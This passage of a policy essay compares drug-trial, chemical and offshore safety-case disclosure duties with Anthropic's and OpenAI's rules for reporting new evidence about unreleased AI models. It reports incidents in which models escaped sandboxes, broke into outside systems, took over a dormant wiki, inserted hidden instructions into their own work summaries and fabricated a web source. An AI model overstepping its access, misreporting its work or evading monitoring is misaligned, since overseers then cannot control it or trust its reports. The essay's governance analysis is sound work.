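If the sponsor keeps collecting data on harmful events after the primary completion date, it generally has a year from the end of that collection to post them. If it stops a trial early, it has 30 days under section 11.64 to update the trial's status and state why. It has 25 days to correct an error it discovers in posted results, and earlier versions stay public on the register so readers can see what changed. The duty to update ends once the sponsor has posted everything required and dealt with any errors the NIH has pointed out, so a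 laboratory finding five years later would not reopen the entry.

The justification here is that the knowledge is useful to others. NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* explains that the final rule was partly meant to prevent researchers from repeating unsuccessful or unsafe trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials, NIH officials argued that results on unapproved products can also help investigators judge the risks to later participants and help doctors decide about related medicines.

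Safety findings about a withheld model, like those about a cancelled drug, can still be useful elsewhere. Other developers use similar training methods, so evidence that one model learned to conceal its failures could help them look for the same fault. It could also help the developer's own staff when they build a successor. The finding may transfer less well than a drug result, because a molecule is the same in any laboratory, while another company's model has different weights and training data. Publication also carries risks, since a detailed account of how a model attacked a computer network might help an attacker. Publishing a summary and giving a regulator a fuller version would reduce that risk.

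Unlike exposure, this justification still applies after the developer has stored or deleted the model. It is the best argument for publishing something about every withheld model from which the developer learned something important. It supports a final account with a correction period better than it supports a file that someone must maintain forever.

### How often sponsors comply

Acceleron's results appeared behind a paywall in 2019, but the company did not post them on the public register. The FDA issued its first Notice of Noncompliance to Acceleron in 2021, and the company supplied the data only after the agency threatened financial penalties, according to TechTarget. Ocugen received a similar notice in 2022 over a phase 3 dry-eye drug trial that had missed its main goals, and submitted the results within the 30 days allowed.

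Many other sponsors have not complied, despite a legal duty with a fixed deadline and a public register. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results on the register for 29.6 per cent of the studies that were very likely to fall under the rule and were past their deadline. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers associated with more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have submitted results without completing the register's quality checks. The 29.6 per cent figure also covers products that reached the market, so it does not measure how often companies report on abandoned ones.

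Weak enforcement probably contributes to this. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 a day, but the FDA had never collected one when TechTarget reported on the reminders. The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only eight formal notices of noncompliance. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency later sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Acceleron and Ocugen both complied once the FDA singled them out, which suggests that a credible threat works.

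Most of the more than 500,000 studies listed on ClinicalTrials.gov in July 2024 fell outside the rule, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. In a sample of 1,051 cancer trials, *Seamless trials in oncology* found posted results for 17.1 per cent of phase 1 trials, which are exempt, against 55.0 per cent of trials that combined phases 1 and 2. The exemption may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups differ in other ways. But a company that abandons a drug after its first safety tests often leaves no public results. An AI rule that exempted early research could also miss withheld models, because a developer may reject a model before anyone outside has seen it.

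The FDA at least knows which results are missing, because sponsors must register their trials. Without a register of frontier models, nobody outside the company could calculate a figure comparable to the 29.6 per cent for withheld models.

### Chemicals that are still in research

The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, has a broader trigger. Section 8(e) applies to anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical in commerce. They must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless they know the agency has already been adequately informed. In guidance revised in 2003, the EPA generally treats 30 calendar days as the limit and asks for faster notice of emergency contamination.

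The duty can apply to a chemical the company has never sold. Section 8 covers manufacture for commercial purposes, and the EPA's reporting rules (40 CFR 704.3) define that phrase to include making a substance for the company's own use in product research and development. A company that makes a new solvent and cancels it after an animal test shows that it damages the nervous system would still have to send the EPA the result if the evidence met the threshold. Medicines and pesticides fall under other laws.

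A company must also normally notify the EPA before it manufactures a new chemical, but section 5(h)(3) exempts small quantities made solely for research, provided that the company tells the researchers about any health risk it has reason to suspect. Internal deployment of an AI model is closely analogous, because a developer could avoid a full release assessment and still have to warn its engineers that the model conceals failed steps.

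Under the EPA's guidance, a company has "obtained" information once any employee capable of appreciating its significance has it. A company can relieve employees of their personal duty to report by setting up an internal procedure, but it must then tell the employee who raised the concern whether the information went to the EPA. The biologists' memorandum in the Elk Creek case would have carried more weight under this approach than it did before the Supreme Court, which held the biologists' silence towards the Corps against it.

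Section 8(e) reflects concern for exposed workers and the regulator's need for information, and both apply to a withheld model in internal use. It is less clear whether the duty continues after research stops. It applies to a person who "manufactures, processes, or distributes", and the present tense leaves room to argue about whether that includes a company that made its last batch years before the evidence arrived. The section also requires notice of a substantial risk, but does not require the company to keep a complete safety file up to date.

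### Installations that are idle or being dismantled

UK law on hazardous installations does require such a file. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain first formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil and gas followed after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

The offshore safety case regulations of 2015 require an operator to have a safety case that the regulator has accepted. Under regulation 24, the operator must revise it when necessary and obtain the regulator's acceptance before making a material change. Regulation 23 requires a thorough review at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator asks for one. These duties continue after production stops, because the wells and equipment can still endanger people on the platform. The operator also needs an accepted revision before dismantling a fixed installation,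 because that work creates new dangers.

Nuclear operators have similar duties under the standard conditions attached to their site licences. Condition 14 covers safety cases from design to decommissioning, and condition 15 requires periodic reviews, which operators usually carry out in depth every ten years. A reactor that has permanently shut down still contains radioactive material, so its operator must continue to show that the site is safe.

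These duties continue because the hazard does, and the scheduled reviews apply even when nobody has reported anything new. A withheld model also remains a hazard for as long as the developer keeps the weights. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. The same reasoning applies well to developers that store model weights.

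The comparison with spent fuel is imperfect, because spent fuel needs constant care while a file of weights on a disconnected disk does nothing. But better software can make unchanged weights more dangerous, and a review at fixed intervals would catch this where one triggered only by incidents would not. The review of a stored model could be short, covering what an attacker could now do with the weights and whether the security is still adequate. A model with broad access to company servers would need a much fuller review, and any major extension of that access would be comparable to a material change to an offshore installation.

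Regular reviews can also become an empty routine. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what managers have already decided, and they cite a 2008 criticism of cases that end up as "shelf-ware". Kierans and colleagues draw on research into Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that people strategically overlooked uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. An outside regulator that can reject the document offers some protection against this, which a company reviewing its own file lacks.

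Unlike a nuclear operator, an AI developer can remove the stored hazard almost at once by deleting every copy of the weights. If the developer keeps them because the model may be useful later, it is reasonable to expect the developer to keep the safety file accurate as well.

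## Anthropic's policy and its reports on unreleased models

Anthropic's scheduled Risk Reports and off-cycle updates resemble the reviews and revisions that British offshore operators must make to their safety cases. Unlike those operators, Anthropic wrote its own rules, decides when they apply and can change them.

The timing rules are in section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic has amended the policy four times since rewriting it in February 2026, so the version matters. Version 3.4 took effect in July and still seemed to be current on 12 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, reports that the newest dated entry on the company's policy page was then the August Risk Report.

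### The regular report

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has deployed publicly as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers an internal model if the company is using it on that date and determines, by the time of publication, that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier Risk Report. The only risks that count for internal models are high-stakes misalignment, which includes sabotage, and automated R&D, in which AI systems dramatically speed up AI research. The report automatically covers any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

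Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July, explaining that staff could write a more thorough report if they did not have to add very recent changes at short notice. A report may mention events after the coverage date, but Anthropic does not promise to cover them completely.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, The Next Web reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The next report is not due until mid-February 2027, so Anthropic could receive evidence on 16 July and not cover it in a Risk Report for seven months without breaching its policy.

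If Anthropic began using an in-scope model internally between two reports, the later report must also explain how the company made that decision and discuss whether it still appears reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information. This is the closest the policy comes to a general duty to supplement, because it applies to new information of any kind. But it covers only decisions made since the last report, so it does not require Anthropic to revisit a decision it has already reviewed when more evidence arrives.

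If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the policy requires Anthropic either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it, generally in a later Risk Report. A failed safeguard on an internal model can therefore be reported publicly even if the model has shown no new ability.

### The 30-day clock

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations. One is when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks here include chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated R&D.

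The other situation arises when Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks from misalignment or automated R&D that are significantly greater than those of any model it has publicly analysed for such risks. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish an analysis. The earlier analyses can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document.

This is a substantial promise, since it obliges the company to describe a model that outsiders may never have used. However, the time limit runs from the company's determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one. Engineers could find worrying logs in June and debate them until September, and the company would still comply if it made its determination then and published in October. The 15-day deadline for drug sponsors has a similar weakness, though sponsors must review evidence promptly.

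Anthropic's employees can object to a delay by anonymously reporting a suspected breach of the policy, and they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy also provides for an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. The reviewer can easily verify that 30 days passed between a determination and a publication, but to discover that managers had put off the determination, the reviewer would need to see the evidence that should have prompted it.

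A less obvious problem is that the rule compares models, and this wording suits the arrival of a more dangerous model much better than the discovery that an old analysis was wrong. If Anthropic publishes an analysis of an internal model in March and learns in June that the model conceals failed steps, the rule, read literally, compares the model's risks with those of a group of publicly analysed models that already includes it. The model's risks can therefore never exceed the group's. Anthropic could interpret the rule more generously and compare the new estimate of risk with the published one.

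The scope of the regular report has the same flaw. Once an internal model has appeared in one Risk Report, it is "covered by a prior Risk Report", so on a literal reading Anthropic could omit it from the next one unless the model was doing large-scale autonomous research. Omitting a model that Anthropic's staff use every day would be odd and would fit poorly with the reports' stated purpose of discussing the risks of its systems candidly, but the text leaves that choice to the company.

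### Evidence that starts no clock

Both rules apply only to models in internal deployment, so they do not cover a stored model. If outside researchers showed that a new prompting method greatly increased the abilities of a whole family of models, Anthropic would not have to publish anything about its stored weights. A model that staff used heavily in the spring and retired before the summer's coverage date may also fall outside the regular report.

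Evidence about an internal model's chemical and biological risks does not start the 30-day period either, possibly because most of the danger comes from outsiders, who cannot use an internal model. But someone who stole the model's weights could use it, and a finding that it could replace scarce weapons expertise would make the weights much more valuable to steal. Under the policy, Anthropic could keep that finding out of public documents until it released the model.

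Anthropic also does not need to publish an update if the new risk is no greater than one it has already described. This saves staff from repeating the same analysis for every similar model. But two models with the same overall rating can fail in different ways. If one hides its mistakes and the other ignores limits on its access, the documentation for one will not help the engineers who supervise the other.

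Anthropic must compare each new internal model with the models it has publicly analysed. This limits the loophole for small increases in risk, because even if each model is only slightly riskier than the last, the increases add up until Anthropic publishes a new analysis. A system card for a new release would reset the baseline.

### How the wording changed during 2026

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had broader language on internal models than version 3.4. Under it, a Risk Report would cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. The text did not name particular kinds of risk, so on its face it could have included a biological capability. Its benchmark was the public models, whereas under version 3.4 an internal model in one Risk Report becomes part of the benchmark for the next, even though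 the public still cannot use it. The changelog does not describe either difference as narrowing the scope, and Anthropic may regard the newer text as a clarification.

In the notes on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said only that version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, refined its approach to off-cycle updates. The current wording probably dates from that version, because none of the five changes Anthropic lists for version 3.4 concerns these updates. The earlier rule seems to have been simpler. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's personal summary of a system card from April, Anthropic had to discuss how a "significantly more capable" new model affected the previous Risk Report.

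If that summary is accurate, the reference point is now everything Anthropic has published about its models' risks, not only the last Risk Report. The company no longer has to explain a risk twice when it first appears in a system card. The change also makes an update less likely, because each system card adds to the set of models that a new model must exceed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners received, better than the text of its policy might suggest. On 7 April 2026 it published a system card and a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The card contains a section on how the model affected the analysis in the most recent Risk Report, which was then less than three months old. In the update, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also said it hoped to extend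 its internal monitoring and reduce the rate of concerning behaviour during training.

It is unclear which rule required these documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was in force at the time. The current version distinguishes "publicly deployed" models from "internally deployed" ones, but does not say which term applies to a model that only selected partners can use. Anthropic had also promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. That promise did not mention release, so it fits a withheld model better than section 3.1 does.

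Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that in April, contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for two of them. Anthropic said it ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside report.

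Anthropic described this incident in its August Risk Report, about four months later. The off-cycle rules would not have required anything sooner, because the model had not become more dangerous. But restricting who can use a withheld model is one of the main safeguards, so an assessment that assumes a small group of approved users is less well supported once others gain access.

### Model 2 and the August report

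The August report covers an unreleased model, Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions of models that it trains and tests internally without intending to release. The report's table of contents lists "Notes on coverage of unreleased models", and the misalignment chapter has a short section headed "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2".

According to a passage quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report described Model 2 as stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas, weaker in others and "overall slightly more capable". Mowshowitz found a larger difference on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. He suggested that Anthropic might have kept Model 2 internal because it was specialised for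 the company's own tasks, or because it was too capable or dangerous to release.

Model 2 also shows how the policy's two comparisons can lead to different results. For the August report, the comparison was with models in earlier Risk Reports, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models had improved greatly since then, so Model 2 could easily have been in scope. For an off-cycle update, the comparison also included Mythos 5, if Anthropic had analysed its risks in the system card it publishes with each release. A model only slightly more capable than Mythos 5 might not have required one. Anthropic could then have used Model 2 for months and first described it publicly in the scheduled report, without missing any deadline.

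SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) is weak evidence for a second unreleased model. It mentions a weaker Model 1, but it relies on another outlet's article and lists the misalignment rating under "Threat Model 2", whereas Anthropic's report lists misalignment as threat model 1.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that on 30 July it had disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August. Both disclosures came after the coverage date of Anthropic's August report, so the company could have left them for the next report. Instead, it took them into account when it raised its misalignment rating. The rating would otherwise have been out of date when the report was published.

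The report also explained why the filters against biological weapons had failed for eleven months. According to Clubic, a setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging of their alerts on the platforms where contractors rated models' answers. Anthropic discovered this after its February report. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check the nearly 133 million exchanges that about 50,000 contractors had produced.

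Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 exchanges, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic still raised its rating of chemical and biological risk, partly because it thought similar undiscovered problems were now more likely to exist.

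This serious correction appeared about four months after the gap had closed. The policy allowed the delay because Anthropic can generally report safeguard failures in its next Risk Report. If Anthropic had been required to correct a published assessment within 30 days of finding a serious error, it would have told readers in the spring.

Risk Reports also leave out facts that outsiders have asked for. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter on 2 September that Anthropic had not answered when he asked how many times in the past year one of its internal models had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment where it was meant to run. Section 3 does not require Anthropic to publish such a count. California law separately requires quarterly summaries of internal-use risk.

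### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic may redact a public Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from attackers. Since version 3.4 of the policy, it must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

The policy requires a full outside review when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated R&D. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

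Actual reviews have been less formal. For the February Risk Report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received the fullest supplement to the report, an unpublished document containing Anthropic's internal review and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research.

METR's comments on the August report's misalignment chapter appeared on 20 October, nearly ten weeks after the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they had relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

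A right of veto is hard to reconcile with the policy, which lets outside reviewers publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. But the full procedure was probably not required in August, because Anthropic had not concluded that any of its models was highly capable. METR expects different terms for its future reviews.

In its public report, Anthropic stated that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of AI progress by less than a factor of two, the level at which its threshold applies. In a separate review, METR calculated from the private version that the figure was 1.97, Zinner reported. The public statement was true, but because the figure was redacted, readers could not tell how close the company was to the threshold. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations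 leaned towards thinking it had not.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended heavy redactions in METR's broader study of the company's research speed. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide research methods, but a weaker one for hiding a single number that shows how near the company is to a safety threshold. METR had also seen test scores for unreleased models, so at least one outside organisation had evidence about them that did not come from a Risk Report.

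### A threshold announced in a prospectus

In November Anthropic determined that it had met the automated R&D threshold, and it reported this on 10 November in an amended prospectus for a planned public share sale. Much of the policy depends on determinations of this kind. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy permits this because the threshold applies if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of AI progress and the other conditions are met. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain.

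As worded, the determination did not start the 30-day deadline, which applies only to a determination about a model already in internal use. It may not have triggered the rule on outside review, since that rule applies to a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Anthropic's plans for operating at the threshold do include externally reviewed Risk Reports, as well as logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these logs for worrying behaviour by employees and other AI systems. If Anthropic carries out the logging plan, it will probably collect much more late evidence about its internal models, and its rules on when to publish such evidence will matter more.

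In a draft prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added in a new draft that this had occurred before. The 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic recognises an acceleration, so it gives little protection if the company recognises it late.

Anthropic revised its prospectus twice in about two weeks. A company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors, and this liability seems to have produced faster public corrections than Anthropic's voluntary policy did. But investors and safety researchers need different information, and the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or a date.

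### The case for and against discretion

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the text at any time and readers have to trust the company. But he counted the periodic Risk Reports among the soft commitments that seemed to matter most. In a companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, he argued that Anthropic had broken earlier promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He thanked the company for admitting openly that it would not keep them, but thought the episode would make later cooperation harder.

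By his account, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new version, replied that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In the policy, Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections.

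This argument may justify flexibility about when to pause, but it is a much weaker reason for flexibility about keeping risk assessments accurate, because a company can correct them without stopping its research or falling behind a competitor. Anthropic would have to protect some secrets, but the redaction rules already let it do so.

A better defence is that a strict timetable can produce hurried work that tells readers little. Anthropic's experience with earlier versions of its policy supports this. Its 2023 policy called for comprehensive testing every three months. The company later found that this had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and it admitted finishing one round three days late. In October 2024 it changed the rule to require a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources and efficiency behind a model, or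 after six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

But the 2024 rule had the advantage of tying reassessment to improvements in a model, whereas version 3.4 has no comparable trigger for retesting an individual model. Anthropic has also rewritten the definition of its automated R&D threshold more than once this year, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It would be unreasonable to expect a precise rule for something so hard to measure, but Anthropic both defines the threshold it is approaching and decides whether that threshold has been reached.

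Anthropic could keep most of this discretion and still make the 30-day promise easier to check. It could record when staff first reported evidence and when managers decided it was significant, and publish both dates with any update. Outsiders could then see how long the decision took.

On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The internal rules matter more during such a pause, because the off-cycle rule for public deployments will rarely apply and the public will learn about new models mainly through the 30-day rule and the scheduled Risk Reports.

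Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also proposed legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the proposal would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block internal use if they found the risks unacceptable. An internal model would then have a risk assessment from the start, and someone outside the company would have a reason to ask whether the assessment was still accurate.

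## OpenAI's rules and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI ties its safety documents mainly to stages such as training, internal use and release, whereas Anthropic also works to a regular schedule. OpenAI's fullest public record of a model it withheld dates from 2019, before either company had a written safety framework.

### GPT-2 and its follow-up reports

OpenAI's February 2019 post *Better Language Models and Their Implications* announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

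OpenAI made its first update after three months, in May, when it added a note to the original post, released a medium-sized version, and gave some outside researchers access to the larger ones. It also listed the evidence that would influence further releases, including signs of misuse, how easily people could produce convincing text with each size of model, and how soon others were likely to build something similar.

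In August OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 with a report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The report added results from the outside researchers. A Cornell team found that 72 per cent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for genuine New York Times articles. OpenAI also noted that several other organisations had become able to train a model of the same size.

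OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and updated the report. Readers had given the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector identified about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

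This is close to what the US Supreme Court required of the Army Corps at Elk Creek, although OpenAI did it voluntarily. The full GPT-2 model existed from the start, but people learned a good deal about it over nine months, and OpenAI published what they learned while it was still deciding whether to release the model. GPT-2 is weaker evidence of what a developer will do after giving up on a release, because OpenAI never gave up on releasing it.

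### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create a new kind of danger.

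Staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how OpenAI protects against the resulting risks. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

Many of the safeguards depend on deployment. A model with High biological capabilities needs strong security while OpenAI develops it, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before people outside the company can use it. A model with High cyber capabilities also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

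The promise to publish depends much more on release. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major deployment. A cancelled launch is not a deployment, so the company can keep its reports on a shelved model private. Its employees can ask for a summary of the results, subject to limits on sensitive information.

OpenAI's framework has few rules about new evidence. OpenAI promises to review which categories of danger it tracks, either periodically or when it learns "significant new information", but that review doesn't extend to a model's file. The closest thing to a duty to supplement the file is in the testing rules, which apply again when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes an existing report no longer reasonably applicable. A wider internal rollout could have that effect, and the framework covers significant agents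 (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI deploys only internally. A worrying discovery about a model whose use hasn't changed would not trigger the testing rules. In an emergency, staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group for a fast-track review.

A less prominent provision covers models that have reached the High or Critical threshold in any tracked category. OpenAI requires the argument for such a model's safeguards to hold up against any discovered ability or tendency to undermine them, including by deception. If the model in the June logs had High cyber capabilities, OpenAI could hardly leave the March argument unchanged. The provision would require nothing in response to the logs if the model had not reached either threshold in any category.

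Version 2 of the framework dates from 15 April 2025. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, August 2026) reported that OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting them, so anyone relying on this wording should check for a newer version.

### The framework written for regulators

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code of Practice, has more legal weight. It covers models deployed externally and "in some cases" internal ones, for the risk that they circumvent oversight. A model that misreports its work to the engineers supervising it could easily raise that risk. A stored model is harder to fit within this scope, even though the framework's definition of systemic risk mentions storage.

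When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk of a model, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". This is a useful practice from good safety cases. If the March justification had been written to state that it depended on the model reporting its work honestly, engineers reading the June logs would know at once that it had failed, without having to argue about whether the news was significant.

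OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, effectively admitting that capability assessments go out of date. Yet the framework says only that risk assessments "may take place" throughout a model's life. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary source, reports that OpenAI checks every six months whether its Model Reports need updating. These checks are of limited use for a model that never reaches the market, because it may never have a Model Report.

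### Incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident led OpenAI to change what it records about unreleased models and what it tells the public.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model also took part, and that OpenAI has never publicly named it and has since deactivated it. Almost everything the public knows about this model comes from accounts of the incident.

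OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Their report is still one of the few detailed outside accounts of how an unreleased model behaved.

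More cases then became public, some through sources other than OpenAI. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known and said nothing. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It promised to develop criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity that fell short of a breach.

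The reply shows that much depends on how a developer decides what is new. OpenAI compared the episode with what it had already reported, much as a drug sponsor checks a reaction against the investigator's brochure. But OpenAI had no published rule for making this comparison, and nobody outside the company could check its judgment until a journalist found the story.

On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework alongside six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the framework as a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Researchers first report a case to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). OpenAI intends to publish some reports before it has fully dealt with the behaviour. It has also promised more objective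 criteria, which it wants to develop with other companies, researchers and regulators.

Several of the six reports concern unreleased models. On 9 August, OpenAI discovered that one of them had been inserting unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work, and the company identified 27 affected summaries, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Another model, asked about large lakes, found the right answer and then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite a web page. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May. It published the August discovery after about five weeks and the May discovery after nearly four months.

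OpenAI says the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. The reports also don't replace a safety document. A reader learns that an unnamed model did something on a certain date, but usually cannot tell which risk assessment relied on the assumption that it wouldn't. A short note in each report naming the affected assessments would fix this without revealing much. Even so, publishing regularly on unreleased models is a real commitment that doesn't depend on a launch.

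### From the September pause to safety cases

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also began to collect evidence much faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) summarises the changes the company announced in August. OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use, and it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. When an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

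These are deadlines for stopping a model. They produce better records, but they don't require anyone to compare those records with the existing safety documentation.

The system was tested on 20 September, when a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI told the public on 25 September, far more quickly than it had for most of the six earlier cases. It paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

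On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The post concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and that this documentation would ideally be a full safety case.

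The word "continuing" makes this more demanding than a check before launch. A training run can last for weeks, and the model changes throughout. If staff must have adequate documentation each time they resume or extend the run, they must first address evidence from the previous stretch. A developer could therefore cancel a model's release and still have to update its documentation before training it further.

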